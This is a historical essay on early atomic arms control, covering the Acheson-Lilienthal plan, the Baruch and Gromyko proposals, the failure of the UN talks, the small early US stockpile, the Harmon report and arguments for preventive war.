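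The rule makes a mine easy to interpret once someone has found it. For finding mines, the board relied largely on geology. Uranium is widespread in small amounts, but the experts it consulted thought that rich deposits formed only under special conditions, so the Authority's geologists could concentrate on limited areas and come to know them better than any government did. The board also argued that a secret program on a threatening scale would need so many difficult operations, from the mine to the finished bomb, that nobody could hide the whole program. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could then ask the government to let inspectors in. The board did not say what would happen if the government refused, though other nations would presumably treat a refusal as a warning.

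Geology was a weak point of the plan. According to Wu, Fred Searls, a mining engineer on the American delegation that took up the plan, doubted that anyone could manage all the sources of raw material. Summerscales adds that by the 1950s uranium had proved to be more abundant than people had believed.

The plan still included inspection. The Authority would choose its deposits and design its plants partly for ease of auditing, which no outside inspector could do. Its engineers would visit licensed reactors mainly to give technical advice, but would also see what was going on there. Because it would be in the power business, it would hear about demands for electricity large enough to suggest a secret enrichment plant. The plan would abolish national bomb laboratories, and the Authority would do its own research, including on bombs, so that nobody could surprise it with a new method. The board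 thought that this work would attract able scientists, and that ignorance of what atomic explosives could do was itself dangerous.

### Protection by plants in other countries

The Authority would have to put its reactors and enrichment plants in some country's territory, and that country could send in troops. The board accepted this. It thought a United Nations guard might be desirable but would be "little more than a token" against the host country's army.

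The board's solution in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations according to a plan written into the charter. The board called the result a strategic balance. In 1946 Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all in the United States, so other countries had to trust American intentions or start secret programs of their own. They could feel safer only as the Authority built similar plants on their soil. This proposal was startling to American readers because it presumably meant building plants in the Soviet Union that could make material for bombs. Strategy would also take priority over economics, so a country that needed electricity could not demand a plutonium reactor if that would upset the balance. A country chosen to host one could still decide where to put it within its borders and how to use the power.

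If one nation then seized the plants on its territory, the others could take over theirs. The board estimated that the violator would need a year or more to make enough bombs to have an important influence on a war. Suppose that country A seizes its plants on January 1, country B takes over its own a month later, and each needs twelve months to make its bombs. A will have bombs one month before B. If B's government takes six months to decide what to do, A's monopoly will last six months. The scheme therefore depends on prompt responses and on plants of roughly equal capacity.

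This can be called latent deterrence, because the threat comes from the capacity to make weapons rather than from existing ones. Nobody in the scheme owns a bomb, but A has reason to leave the plants alone because B could soon have as many bombs as A. The most centralized security system that any government had seriously considered therefore ultimately relied on several powers restraining one another. The Authority would keep them all about a year away from the bomb and make the first move towards it obvious. Acheson and Conant seem to have understood the plan in much this way. Wu reports that both described it primarily as a "warning device."

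The plan therefore shared some of deterrence's problems. A reactor complex is large, fixed and impossible to conceal, and under the plan everyone would know where each one was. A country that seized the plants on its own territory might bomb its rival's plants the same day with ordinary explosives. If it succeeded, the rival would be in the position of South with all its bombers on two airfields. The board's discussion of where to put the plants did not address this possibility. A country with no plants on its territory would also have to rely on how the countries that had them reacted.

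The balance was only one precaution against seizure. The Authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material as small as economics and engineering allowed. It would store as much of the material as possible in a low concentration or a denatured form, so that a government that seized it could not quickly make it into a bomb.

### Denaturing and warning time

The Franck Report had mentioned denaturing, the addition of an isotope to nuclear fuel, as a possible answer to the problem of legal stockpiles, and the board made wide use of the idea. Chemistry cannot remove the added isotope, so a violator would need a separation plant of the same general kind as Oak Ridge, though smaller. The board was willing to let nations run power reactors because separating the isotope would take a violator a long time, during which other countries could respond.

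Newspaper readers overestimated how much of a safeguard denaturing was, and they could not check because the technical facts were secret. Groves called together scientists from the project, and a State Department (1946) press release of April 9 carried their statement. Twelve people signed it, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, who were on the board. They agreed that denaturing would probably help, but said that no system could rely on it alone. With some explosives, they said, denaturing would make a weapon much less effective but still possible. They did not say which explosives.

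They also estimated warning time, the interval between a detectable violation and a usable weapon. These estimates appear below with the board's own figures.

| What the violator does | Time before it has bombs | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Seizes the Authority's plants | A year or more, for enough bombs to affect a war | Barnard and colleagues |
| Diverts the fuel of one licensed power reactor | Perhaps two or three years, for a small number | Barnard and colleagues |
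| Builds plants to remove the denaturant and processes the fuel | Probably one to three years, for a significant number | State Department |
| Uses such plants, already built and ready | At least some months, for significant production | State Department |

The last row is the troublesome one because a government could secretly build a separation plant first and divert its fuel afterwards, leaving other countries a few months' notice instead of two or three years. The scientists therefore advised against counting on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no separation plants existed. Denaturing was supposed to reduce the need for inspection, but it worked well only if inspectors could establish that there were no hidden plants, which is one of the hardest things for them to do.

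Wu wrote in 1972 that denaturing had not been demonstrated in practice after 25 years. The principle is sound at least for uranium, since natural uranium is in effect already denatured by its uranium-238. The board warned that better bomb designs might one day make denatured material usable, and gave this as an example of why the Authority would need to keep reviewing the line between safe and dangerous work.

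### How much the physics might change

A plan built around uranium would be useless if someone found another way to release atomic energy. A high official had reportedly predicted that atomic energy would soon come from common materials such as clay. The board dismissed this because it thought the physics behind uranium's unique role was too well established for new discoveries to overturn. It also thought a system that held for a decade or two would be good enough. An Authority already in operation could add a new material to its list far more easily than governments could set up an Authority from nothing.

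The other known source of atomic energy was fusion, the joining of very light nuclei that powers the sun. Barnard and colleagues wrote that maintaining such reactions on earth would not be possible in the foreseeable future. This was badly wrong if it was meant to cover hydrogen bombs. The board was most likely writing about power and keeping silent about weapons, though the text does not settle it. The passage concerns the conditions inside the sun, where gravity holds hot matter together so that the reaction can continue, and does not mention explosives. A power plant would need some substitute for gravity, while a bomb has to hold its fuel together only for an instant. The board also stated that it had left out some facts for security reasons, and Bush and Conant, who sat on the committee that received the report, had discussed hydrogen bombs in writing in 1944.

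Whatever the reason for the omission, anyone who knew only the published plan would have judged the danger by the bombs of 1945. They would have had no reason to ask how a much more powerful weapon might affect the balance between countries a year away from building one.

### The transition

The board's first draft put a survey of raw materials first but otherwise gave little detail on how to get from an American monopoly to international ownership. Acheson's committee insisted on more. In Wu's account, Bush argued that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a large army, so giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviets stronger. Acheson saw the early steps as a test of whether other countries meant to cooperate. Groves wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible, to show Americans where they would stand if someone cheated. The consultants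 disliked the idea because they feared that a timetable would imply distrust and make the plan look like an American product, but they wrote the section themselves because otherwise somebody else would.

The final version set out stages for both physical things and information. The Authority would take control of raw materials first, then production plants, and finally explosives, following the order in which a bomb is made. The board fixed only the first step, arguing in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that nothing else could succeed until the Authority controlled raw materials, and left most of the remaining schedule to negotiation.

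Information would also be shared in stages. The UN commission would need enough theory to judge whether the plan could work. The Authority would receive most of the remaining science when governments set it up, and industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants. The Authority would learn how to build a bomb only at the last stage, when it took over research on explosives.

Acheson's committee tried to estimate how much time the first disclosures would save a rival. It judged that a country with the industry, scientists and ore to build a bomb within five years might finish as much as a year sooner. It seriously doubted that any country except Britain and Canada could build one that fast, and thought the disclosures would make little difference to a slower program. The board wrote that the saving might be a year or so or might be insignificant, depending on what the rival already knew.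 Most of the information was going to come out anyway. A committee of wartime laboratory heads had sorted the project's secrets into those to publish at once, those to publish eventually for the sake of American security, and those to keep unless there was effective international control. Everything the UN commission needed that was not already public fell into the first two groups. Neither Acheson's committee nor the board took into account Soviet espionage at Los Alamos, which probably made the disclosures even less useful to a rival.

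Under the schedule, the United States would keep its bombs, plants and trained staff where they were during the early stages, which protected it much more than secrecy did. Acheson's committee noted that the country could keep making bombs after the Authority came into being and would have to stop only at a later date that its government would choose. The board assured its readers that if the plan broke down along the way, the United States would be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons.

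Other governments could read this assurance too. A country without the bomb would have to admit foreign geologists and hand over its uranium in the first stage, while the Americans might still be adding to their stockpile and had not said when they would stop. The board recognized that the timetable might decide whether other nations accepted the plan, but it left this to the negotiators and treated it as separate from whether the Authority would work once it existed.

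## The Baruch Plan, the Soviet answer and the failure to agree

The board of consultants had left the timetable to the negotiators. On March 18, 1946, two days after the board signed its report, Truman named Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties, and he had strong views of his own. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman chose him largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted the choice.

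Baruch disliked the publication of the board's report because he thought it reduced him to a "messenger boy." He asked the board and Acheson's committee to stay on as advisers, but they declined, partly because they wanted to be free to oppose him. John Hancock, one of several bankers on the delegation, was against keeping the board. Wu quotes his complaint that scientists carried the inelasticity of their field into politics, though most of the board's members were executives. The groups met a few times, but the people who had designed the plan had no regular part in presenting it.

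### Punishment, the veto and the bombs

Baruch presented the American proposal at the Commission's first meeting on June 14. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the board's design. An Authority would own or manage the dangerous activities, license the rest and spread its plants around the world. The board had wanted the Authority to run uranium mines itself, but under Baruch's proposal governments and companies could keep mining under the Authority's control. He also warned that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing, and he insisted that the Authority's staff must be able to enter and leave every country. His main additions concerned violations.

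Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offenses: having or using a bomb, having or separating material suitable for a bomb, seizing the Authority's property, willfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without a license. He left the choice of penalties to the negotiators and asked only that they be as immediate and certain as possible.

The board had not dealt with punishment for violations. Its members expected a serious violation to lead to war, and they thought the question of how governments would organize that war was political. When Baruch raised the idea of penalties with the board and Acheson's committee, everyone in both groups opposed it. Lilienthal conceded that the plan provided only a warning, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch thought the American people should know how little a warning amounted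 to.

His demand for penalties led Baruch to challenge the veto, which each of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could use to block the punishment of itself or an ally. He proposed removing the veto for atomic violations only. He argued that there would be no time for long debates. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. In private he put the warning time at three months to a year. The board's plan depended on other countries reacting promptly, so he had found a real weakness in it.

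Baruch also had little faith in deterrence. "The terror created by weapons has never stopped man from employing them," he told the Commission. If he was right, national arsenals would sooner or later lead to atomic war, however much each side feared the other. But the claim was too strong even in 1946. Britain, Germany and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War, and none used it in battle against the others. Japan used gas in China, which could not retaliate with gas. This fits Brodie's view that the fear of retaliation restrains governments, but it is weak evidence about atomic bombs, because gas was never likely to decide a war in a day.

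The last important part of the speech was about the American arsenal. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how once governments had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violations. Baruch gave no date and did not say who would judge whether the system was adequate.

### Did the veto matter?

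Several Americans thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the United Nations' voting rules. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse and those rules would hardly matter. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that the other signatories would then be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war.

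Baruch's own delegation came close to conceding the point. In July it submitted a memorandum on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognizes countries' right to defend themselves, alone or together, against an armed attack. The memorandum suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include some preparations for an atomic attack. Under such a definition, other countries could respond to the seizure of a reactor without waiting for the Security Council.

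Baruch's position had some merit, because a rule agreed in advance might have made it harder for hesitant governments to put off a decision. It would also have covered a violation by a permanent member's smaller ally, where governments had options between world war and doing nothing.

But the demand made the plan easier to oppose. In 1945 the United States had itself wanted the veto, because the administration would not let the United Nations send American troops into action without American consent. The Soviet Union had few friends in the organization, so it had even more reason to value the veto. Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, who wrote a history of the negotiations and judged that Baruch had given the Soviets a chance to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason." They could defend the unity of the great powers instead of explaining what inspection they would accept.

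In 1947 the Soviet government proposed that the control body take decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases." The American side did not take the opportunity to ask which cases were appropriate. Wu attributes this to Baruch's rigidity, but Baruch had resigned after the Commission's vote in December 1946, so his successors must share the blame.

### Gromyko's proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on June 19 with a proposal that put the ban on bombs first. Under his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), countries would promise never to use atomic weapons and to stop making and storing them. They would destroy all their stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Gromyko restated these terms two years later, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *Three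 Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), and added that each country would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violators. He also proposed two committees, one on the exchange of scientific information and the other on how to make sure countries complied.

| Question | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What comes early | A survey of the world's uranium and thorium | A ban on atomic weapons |
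| When American bombs go | When control works and penalties exist; no date | Within three months of the treaty's entry into force |
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority | National governments |
| Inspection | Free access for the Authority's staff | A committee would study it; later, periodic visits to declared plants |
| Punishment | The Security Council, without a veto | National laws, and the Security Council with the veto |

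Only the United States had bombs to destroy. Their destruction could have been reversed, because taking a bomb apart leaves the fissile material, which can go into another bomb. When the Commission discussed a Soviet amendment on destruction in 1947, the American delegate said that control of this material was the real issue. The Soviet delegate would not discuss control apart from destruction, and the Commission could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

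Gromyko argued that nobody can design controls without first deciding what they are for, and that a ban on the bomb would give inspectors something to enforce. He accepted that a country might break the ban, but said this was true of every treaty. Dmitry Manuilsky, who represented Soviet Ukraine, used an analogy to make the same case in June 1948, in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948). He imagined that Chicago had decided to stop the slaughter of cattle. The simple course would be to ban it and enforce the ban, but the butchers would demand that the city first take control of the ore used to make the steel for their knives. Manuilsky added that nobody had insisted on controlling the world's chemical industry before banning chemical warfare.

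According to a newspaper report headed *Soviet's Proposal*, Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch representative, had already listed for the Commission bans that countries had broken, including those on poisoning wells and on certain explosive projectiles. The comparison with cattle also leaves out the reason for starting with ore. A butcher who secretly breaks the ban gains a little money, but a country that secretly kept a few bombs would have the monopoly that Brodie feared. Manuilsky complained that the Americans wanted to control things instead of the actions of men. This fairly described the board's rule on mines, which ignored the owner's motives.

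In July 1946 Gromyko told a committee of the Commission that the committee greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which could not guarantee peace and conflicted with national sovereignty. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that he also denied wanting to leave punishment entirely to national governments, since the Security Council could impose sanctions. The Soviet Union, however, could veto those sanctions.

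### From Molotov's speech to the vote of December 1946

The United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, less than a month after Baruch's speech. Later that month Gromyko said his government could not accept the American proposals as a whole or in part. The Commission set aside the political dispute and asked a scientific committee whether effective control was technically possible. The committee reported in October that it found no basis in the available scientific facts for supposing that effective control was technically impossible. Nearly all those facts came from published American reports, and the Soviet member called the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional."

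The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, describes documents that give some idea of what was happening on the Soviet side. On October 12 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to the Foreign Minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, and to Lavrentii Beria, one of Stalin's closest associates. He warned that the Soviet position was weak because the country appeared to oppose any kind of verification. On October 28 Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary.

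In a speech to the UN General Assembly the next day, Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly and warned that the other side might find atomic bombs of its own, "and perhaps something else." He also called for a general reduction of armaments, with a ban on atomic weapons as the most important part. Baruch had wanted to propose disarmament covering all weapons, but Byrnes had told him to keep to atomic energy, so the Soviet Union could now present its plan as the broader one.

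American delegates replied that Molotov had said nothing about inspection. On November 7 he asked Stalin for permission to add a call for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later, so the Soviet position had moved, at least on paper, from disparaging inspection to proposing it. But keeping inspection under the Security Council would have preserved the veto, and Molotov's message was mainly about answering American criticism.

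Stalin could compromise when he wanted an agreement. In the same weeks, Molotov was negotiating peace treaties with Italy and Germany's other wartime allies. Stalin wanted those treaties finished and told him to make "all possible concessions" to Byrnes, according to Vladimir Pechatnov's (1999) study of Stalin's correspondence, *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*. Molotov soon made concessions on Trieste. Holloway describes no similar instruction on atomic energy. Stalin also knew how to use a debate he did not expect to win. In a separate UN debate on troops stationed abroad, he reassured Molotov that a Soviet proposal would embarrass the other governments even if it failed.

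Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year. On December 5 he submitted findings for the Commission's report, which closely followed the American plan. Gromyko sent the text to Moscow on December 16, which gave his government time to consider its position (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). On December 30 ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for the report, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

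### What the Soviet Union vetoed, and when

The Soviet Union vetoed the Baruch Plan in mid-1948, not in 1946 as many accounts say. The vote in December 1946 took place in the Commission, where nobody had a veto, and the report passed. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place this vote in the Security Council, but they are right that people understood the abstentions as an effective veto, since the report had to go to the Council next. A press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, a collection on that year, shows that observers expected the argument over the veto to resume there.

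| Date | Body and question | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 30, 1946 | Commission, first report | 10 for, 2 abstaining | The Security Council sends the problem back in March 1947 |
| September 1947 | Commission, second report | 10 for, Soviet Union against, Poland abstaining | The Council does not take it up that year |
| June 22, 1948 | Security Council, approval of the reports | 9 for, Soviet Union and Ukraine against | Soviet veto |
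| June 22, 1948 | Security Council, sending the reports to the General Assembly | 9 for, 2 abstaining | Adopted |
| Autumn 1948 | General Assembly, approval of the majority plan | 40 for, 6 against, 4 abstaining | Adopted, but not binding |

The U.S. State Department record of June 22, 1948, confirms that the Soviet vote that day amounted to a veto. But the Council was voting only on whether to approve a set of reports. The Commission had never produced a finished treaty, so approval would not have created an Authority.

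Some of the Commission's work between those votes answered reasonable objections. Its first report no longer required the Authority to own mines or ore in the ground. The second report described the Authority as a trustee and said that the distribution of plants among countries should be set by treaty, not by the Authority's officials. It also made 21 proposals on the rights and limits of inspectors, including when they would need a warrant.

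None of this addressed the main Soviet objections. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it would let foreigners interfere in a country's internal life. The Soviet Union would accept periodic inspections of declared plants but not inspectors who lived in the country. The majority complained that the Soviet proposals practically ignored secret plants, which mattered most.

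In May 1948 the Commission reported that it had reached an impasse and asked to suspend its work, but the General Assembly insisted on more talks. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that in 1949 the Commission's working committee concluded that "no useful purpose" would come from going over rejected proposals again. In November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Assembly agreed to suspend the Commission's work.

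### Who would go first

Staging, the order in which each side gives up information, plants and weapons, was probably a harder problem than the veto. Wallace, whom Truman asked to leave the cabinet after he publicly criticized American policy, compared it to a card game. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe. The Baruch Plan asked the Soviet Union to show both its cards at the start, after which the Americans would decide "whether we want to continue to play the game." Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could walk away after the early stages having lost very little.

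If the survey of raw materials had taken a year and the talks had then broken down, the United States would still have had all its bombs and factories. It would also have known roughly how much uranium the Soviet Union had, where the mines were and how soon the Soviets might have enough for a bomb. The Soviet Union would have learned about ore deposits elsewhere and some science, much of which the Americans had already decided to publish.

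Gromyko's sequence, with disarmament before inspection, would have shifted the risk to the United States. If the United States destroyed its bombs in three months and the talks on inspection then broke down, the Soviet Union would still have its large army and whatever it was doing in secret. The Americans could rebuild their arsenal, but for a time they would have no bombs and no way of knowing whether anyone else was making them. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Baruch asked why America alone should make sacrifices for good will.

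Both governments had reasonable arguments, but their sacrifices differed in how easily each could be undone. The United States could replace any bombs it gave up if it kept its fissile material and factories, whereas the Soviet Union could not make the locations of its mines secret again after disclosing them. The United States might therefore have been able to give up a few bombs first at less risk than its leaders supposed.

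The United States had very few bombs to protect. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stockpile at about seven in January 1946, when one military plan assumed 196. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the real number in 1947, so even he had not known the size of the arsenal the Americans were refusing to give up. Dismantling part of it in public might have shown Moscow how small it was, which would have been awkward while the United States was sending its soldiers home and relying on the bomb instead.

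The Commission proposed that the treaty set out the stages and let the Commission decide when each was complete. The Americans could usually count on ten of its twelve votes. A Soviet official reading this would have concluded that the United States and its friends would decide when the United States had to disarm. The Commission said in its third report that adding detail was pointless until everyone agreed on the basic principles of control, but for the Soviet Union, the date on which American bombs would disappear was one of those principles.

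### Inspection and exposure to attack

Even with a fairer timetable, inspection would still have been dangerous for the country being inspected. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman analyze this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), and Zaidi and Dafoe apply their argument to 1946. Inspectors have to see enough to reassure other countries that nobody is cheating, but a rival may also learn from what they see where to strike and how weak the defenses are.

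One way to put the argument is to let R be the least inspection that would reassure one side, and S the most that the other side can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if

R ≤ S

If R is larger than S, two governments that both sincerely wanted to disarm could still fail to agree, because the inspectors one of them needed would make the other too easy to attack.

In 1946 R was very high, because a handful of hidden bombs could be decisive in a disarmed world and a secret mine or separation plant might be anywhere in the Soviet Union. Inspectors would have had to travel widely and look inside places that had nothing to do with atomic energy, just to confirm that. S was very low, because the Soviet Union could not retaliate with atomic bombs and American bases lay around it. American bomber crews did not know exactly where to go, which gave it some protection, but an inspector who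 found no uranium in a factory would still know where the factory was and what it made. Pechatnov describes a country suffering from famine in the autumn of 1946, which gave the government another reason to keep foreigners from looking around.

If South, in the earlier example, had relied on hiding its bombers instead of scattering them, even honest inspectors from North would have revealed the bombers' locations to North's air force.

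The board had tried to lower R by making every unauthorized mine illegal, whatever its purpose, but inspectors would still have had to find the mines. The warrants the Commission proposed would have protected governments from arbitrary searches, but a search with a warrant would have revealed just as much about possible targets.

S depends partly on what a country could do after an attack. If its forces can survive even when the enemy knows where they are, it can more safely let inspectors see them. The Soviet Union in 1946 was in the opposite position. International control was most attractive before a second country had the bomb, but that was also when the Soviet Union had most to fear from inspection.

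Coe and Vaynman's argument helps explain the Soviet refusal without assuming that Stalin meant to attack anyone. It does not prove that agreement was impossible, because nobody measured R or S. The Soviet offer of periodic inspections also suggests that S was above zero.

### Why the talks failed

Holloway gives most weight to Stalin's determination to have a bomb. Stalin had started a crash program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused that decision. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of the Soviet documents, concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or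 desirable. According to Pechatnov, Stalin thought after Hiroshima that extra toughness was the best way to devalue the American bomb.

This is good evidence of what Stalin did, but weaker evidence of what he might have accepted. The United States also kept making bombs during the talks. Gromyko was recalling events from decades earlier, and by his account Stalin's refusal depended partly on what he expected from Truman. Still, nothing in the cables suggests that Stalin was looking for terms on which he could stop.

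Among critics of the American terms, the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett argued in 1948 that the Soviet Union had sound reasons to refuse a plan that would put its atomic industry under a body with a Western majority while the Americans kept their bombs. The historian Larry Gerber later linked the plan to a broader American effort to shape the postwar world to suit the United States. In *The Quest for Security* (1974), Barton Bernstein also criticized American policy but concluded that neither government was willing to take the risks the other required.

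The critics are right that the offer was lopsided and that Baruch made it worse. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. But the provisions Gromyko condemned most fiercely, international ownership and free access, came from the board's report and would have remained without Baruch's additions. A better negotiator would have offered a more attractive timetable and avoided the quarrel over the veto, but would probably still have failed over ownership and access.

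Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko stress mutual distrust in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008). There was plenty of it in the few months before Baruch's speech, when the public learned of a Soviet atomic spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline for leaving Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Distrust explains why neither side would go first, but it is a less independent cause than it looks, because each government had good grounds for it. The Soviet Union was spying on the Americans and building a bomb, and the Americans wanted to keep theirs for as long as they could.

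The two governments also had different ideas of how long the monopoly would last. Wu argues that the United States overestimated the time until a Soviet bomb, which encouraged it to think it could insist on its own terms. If Groves was right that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away, the Soviet Union would have to resume negotiations. Stalin knew far more about his own program and had no reason to make large concessions in return for American restraint if he could have a bomb within a few years. Each side could think that waiting would improve its position, which gave both less reason to compromise.

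Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined," meaning that there were several causes and removing one of them would not have been enough. This seems right. They list some distant conditions under which things might have gone differently:

- The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior position, perhaps if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945.
- The two countries might have had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia.
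- They might have been equal in both conventional and nuclear forces.
- Their leaders might have looked much further ahead or been far more afraid of an arms race.
- The United States might have stopped the Soviet program by force or threats, which some Americans soon proposed.

Equal arsenals would have helped most with staging, since two countries with a hundred bombs each can dismantle them one for one. But the Soviet Union could have reached equality only by building bombs, and the plan was meant to produce an agreement before it built any.

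### How far 1946 was a real choice

An Atomic Development Authority needed the consent of both the United States and the Soviet Union, so no government in 1946 could on its own choose it over rival arsenals, only decide what to offer and what to refuse.

Stalin had probably made his choice in August 1945. He could have slowed his program and offered more inspection, but that would have meant accepting a long period of inferiority in return for an American promise with no date. It is hard to imagine him accepting those terms, and a less suspicious Soviet leader might also have refused them.

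Truman had more room to make concessions. He could have stopped making bombs during the talks, as Stimson had suggested in 1945, postponed the Bikini tests, dropped the demand about the veto and stated exactly what would have to happen before the United States gave up its bombs. With so few bombs in the stockpile, a pause of some months would have been a small military sacrifice, and it might have shown whether Stalin was interested in an agreement on any terms. But Truman did not know how small the stockpile was, some of his advisers expected the monopoly to last for many years, and Congress was watching for any sign of a giveaway.

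The other members of the Commission improved the text, but they had no bombs to give up and could not make either great power go first. So in 1946 it was mainly up to the United States to decide how seriously to test Soviet intentions. A serious test would probably have ended in a Soviet refusal, but it would have left much less doubt about whether Stalin's aims or Baruch's terms had caused it.

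## The American monopoly, preventive war and the hydrogen bomb, 1946 to 1953

As the UN talks deadlocked, the United States came to rely on atomic bombs more or less by default. It had sent most of its army home, the Soviet Union had kept a large one, and bombs were cheaper than divisions. No theory of deterrence guided the change. Brodie had published the main ideas in 1946, but American war plans treated the bomb as a way to win a war that had already started, and for several years the country had too few bombs to be confident of winning.

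### A small and secret arsenal

In 1946 the United States had fewer than a dozen bomb cores, the pieces of fissile material at the center of the weapon, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Technical trouble at Hanford threatened to interrupt the supply of plutonium for more. Planners thought they needed about four hundred bombs. Norris notes that the government kept the true totals secret until 1993. The table compares the official Department of Energy figures with Gartner's higher ones.

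| Year | Official number of bombs | Total explosive power, in megatons | Gartner's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. The official series is probably more accurate, since the department had the production records. By either count, the arsenal was tiny while Baruch and Gromyko were arguing over it and grew quickly only after the talks stalled.

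Hardly anyone knew this at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, who had written most of the law on atomic energy, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, did not know either, and McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Kennan never asked.

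### The Harmon report

The war plan in force in early 1949, code-named TROJAN, called for atomic attacks on seventy Soviet urban areas in about thirty days. The Secretary of Defense had asked what such an attack would achieve, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. Harmon, Rice and colleagues answered on May 12, 1949, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, known as the Harmon report. It was the first systematic estimate of what an American atomic attack would do to the Soviet Union and whether it would decide a war.

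The officers expected Soviet industrial capacity to fall temporarily by 30 to 40 percent, with worse damage to oil refining. As many as 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be casualties, out of 28 million in the seventy cities. They thought the Soviet government would neither surrender nor lose its hold on the population. Most citizens would take the bombing as proof that Soviet propaganda had been right about the West, and would become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although shortages of fuel and equipment would later slow it.

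These estimates assumed that every bomb reached its target, because the committee's instructions left the chances of delivery to a separate study, so a real attack would probably have achieved less. The Soviet Union had also just survived a war that killed some 27 million of its people, about ten times as many as the committee expected the bombs to kill.

Harmon and colleagues called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and wanted the United States ready to deliver as many bombs as possible early in a war. The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted their report in July, but regarded its findings on Soviet morale as informed opinion that nobody could test. The intelligence estimate behind the report forecast Soviet campaigns without allowing for atomic attack, because the committee that wrote it did not know when or on what scale the United States meant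 to use the bomb.

In December 1949 the Joint Chiefs approved a new war plan, Offtackle, which, according to Holloway, incorporated the finding that atomic attacks on seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. So more than four years after Hiroshima, American planners expected to use the bomb immediately in a major war but did not expect it to win the war. A country could lose many of its cities to the arsenal of 1949 and keep fighting, even though Truman, Attlee and King had been right in 1945 that there was no adequate defense against the bomb.

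Harmon's committee assessed the bomb's power to win a war, but not whether the prospect of such losses would stop a government from starting one, which was the question that mattered most to Brodie. A government might expect to survive the loss of 2.7 million people and still be unwilling to risk it.

### Preventive war

Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly to force the Soviet Union to accept international control before it had its own bomb. This was another way to centralize security, in which one armed country would impose the arrangement that the UN negotiators had failed to agree on.

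The best-known advocate was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later became a leader of the movement for nuclear disarmament. In the years after Hiroshima he argued that several countries would soon have the bomb and that rival atomic powers would eventually fight a war that could destroy civilization. He believed that only a world authority with a monopoly of the major weapons could prevent this. He thought Stalin would not submit to such an authority voluntarily, but might give way to a threat while he had no bomb. Russell wanted the United States to lead an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join on terms that included international control, and make plain that a refusal could lead to war. He thought the Soviets would probably yield. If they did not, he expected a war then to be less terrible than a later one in which both sides had atomic weapons.

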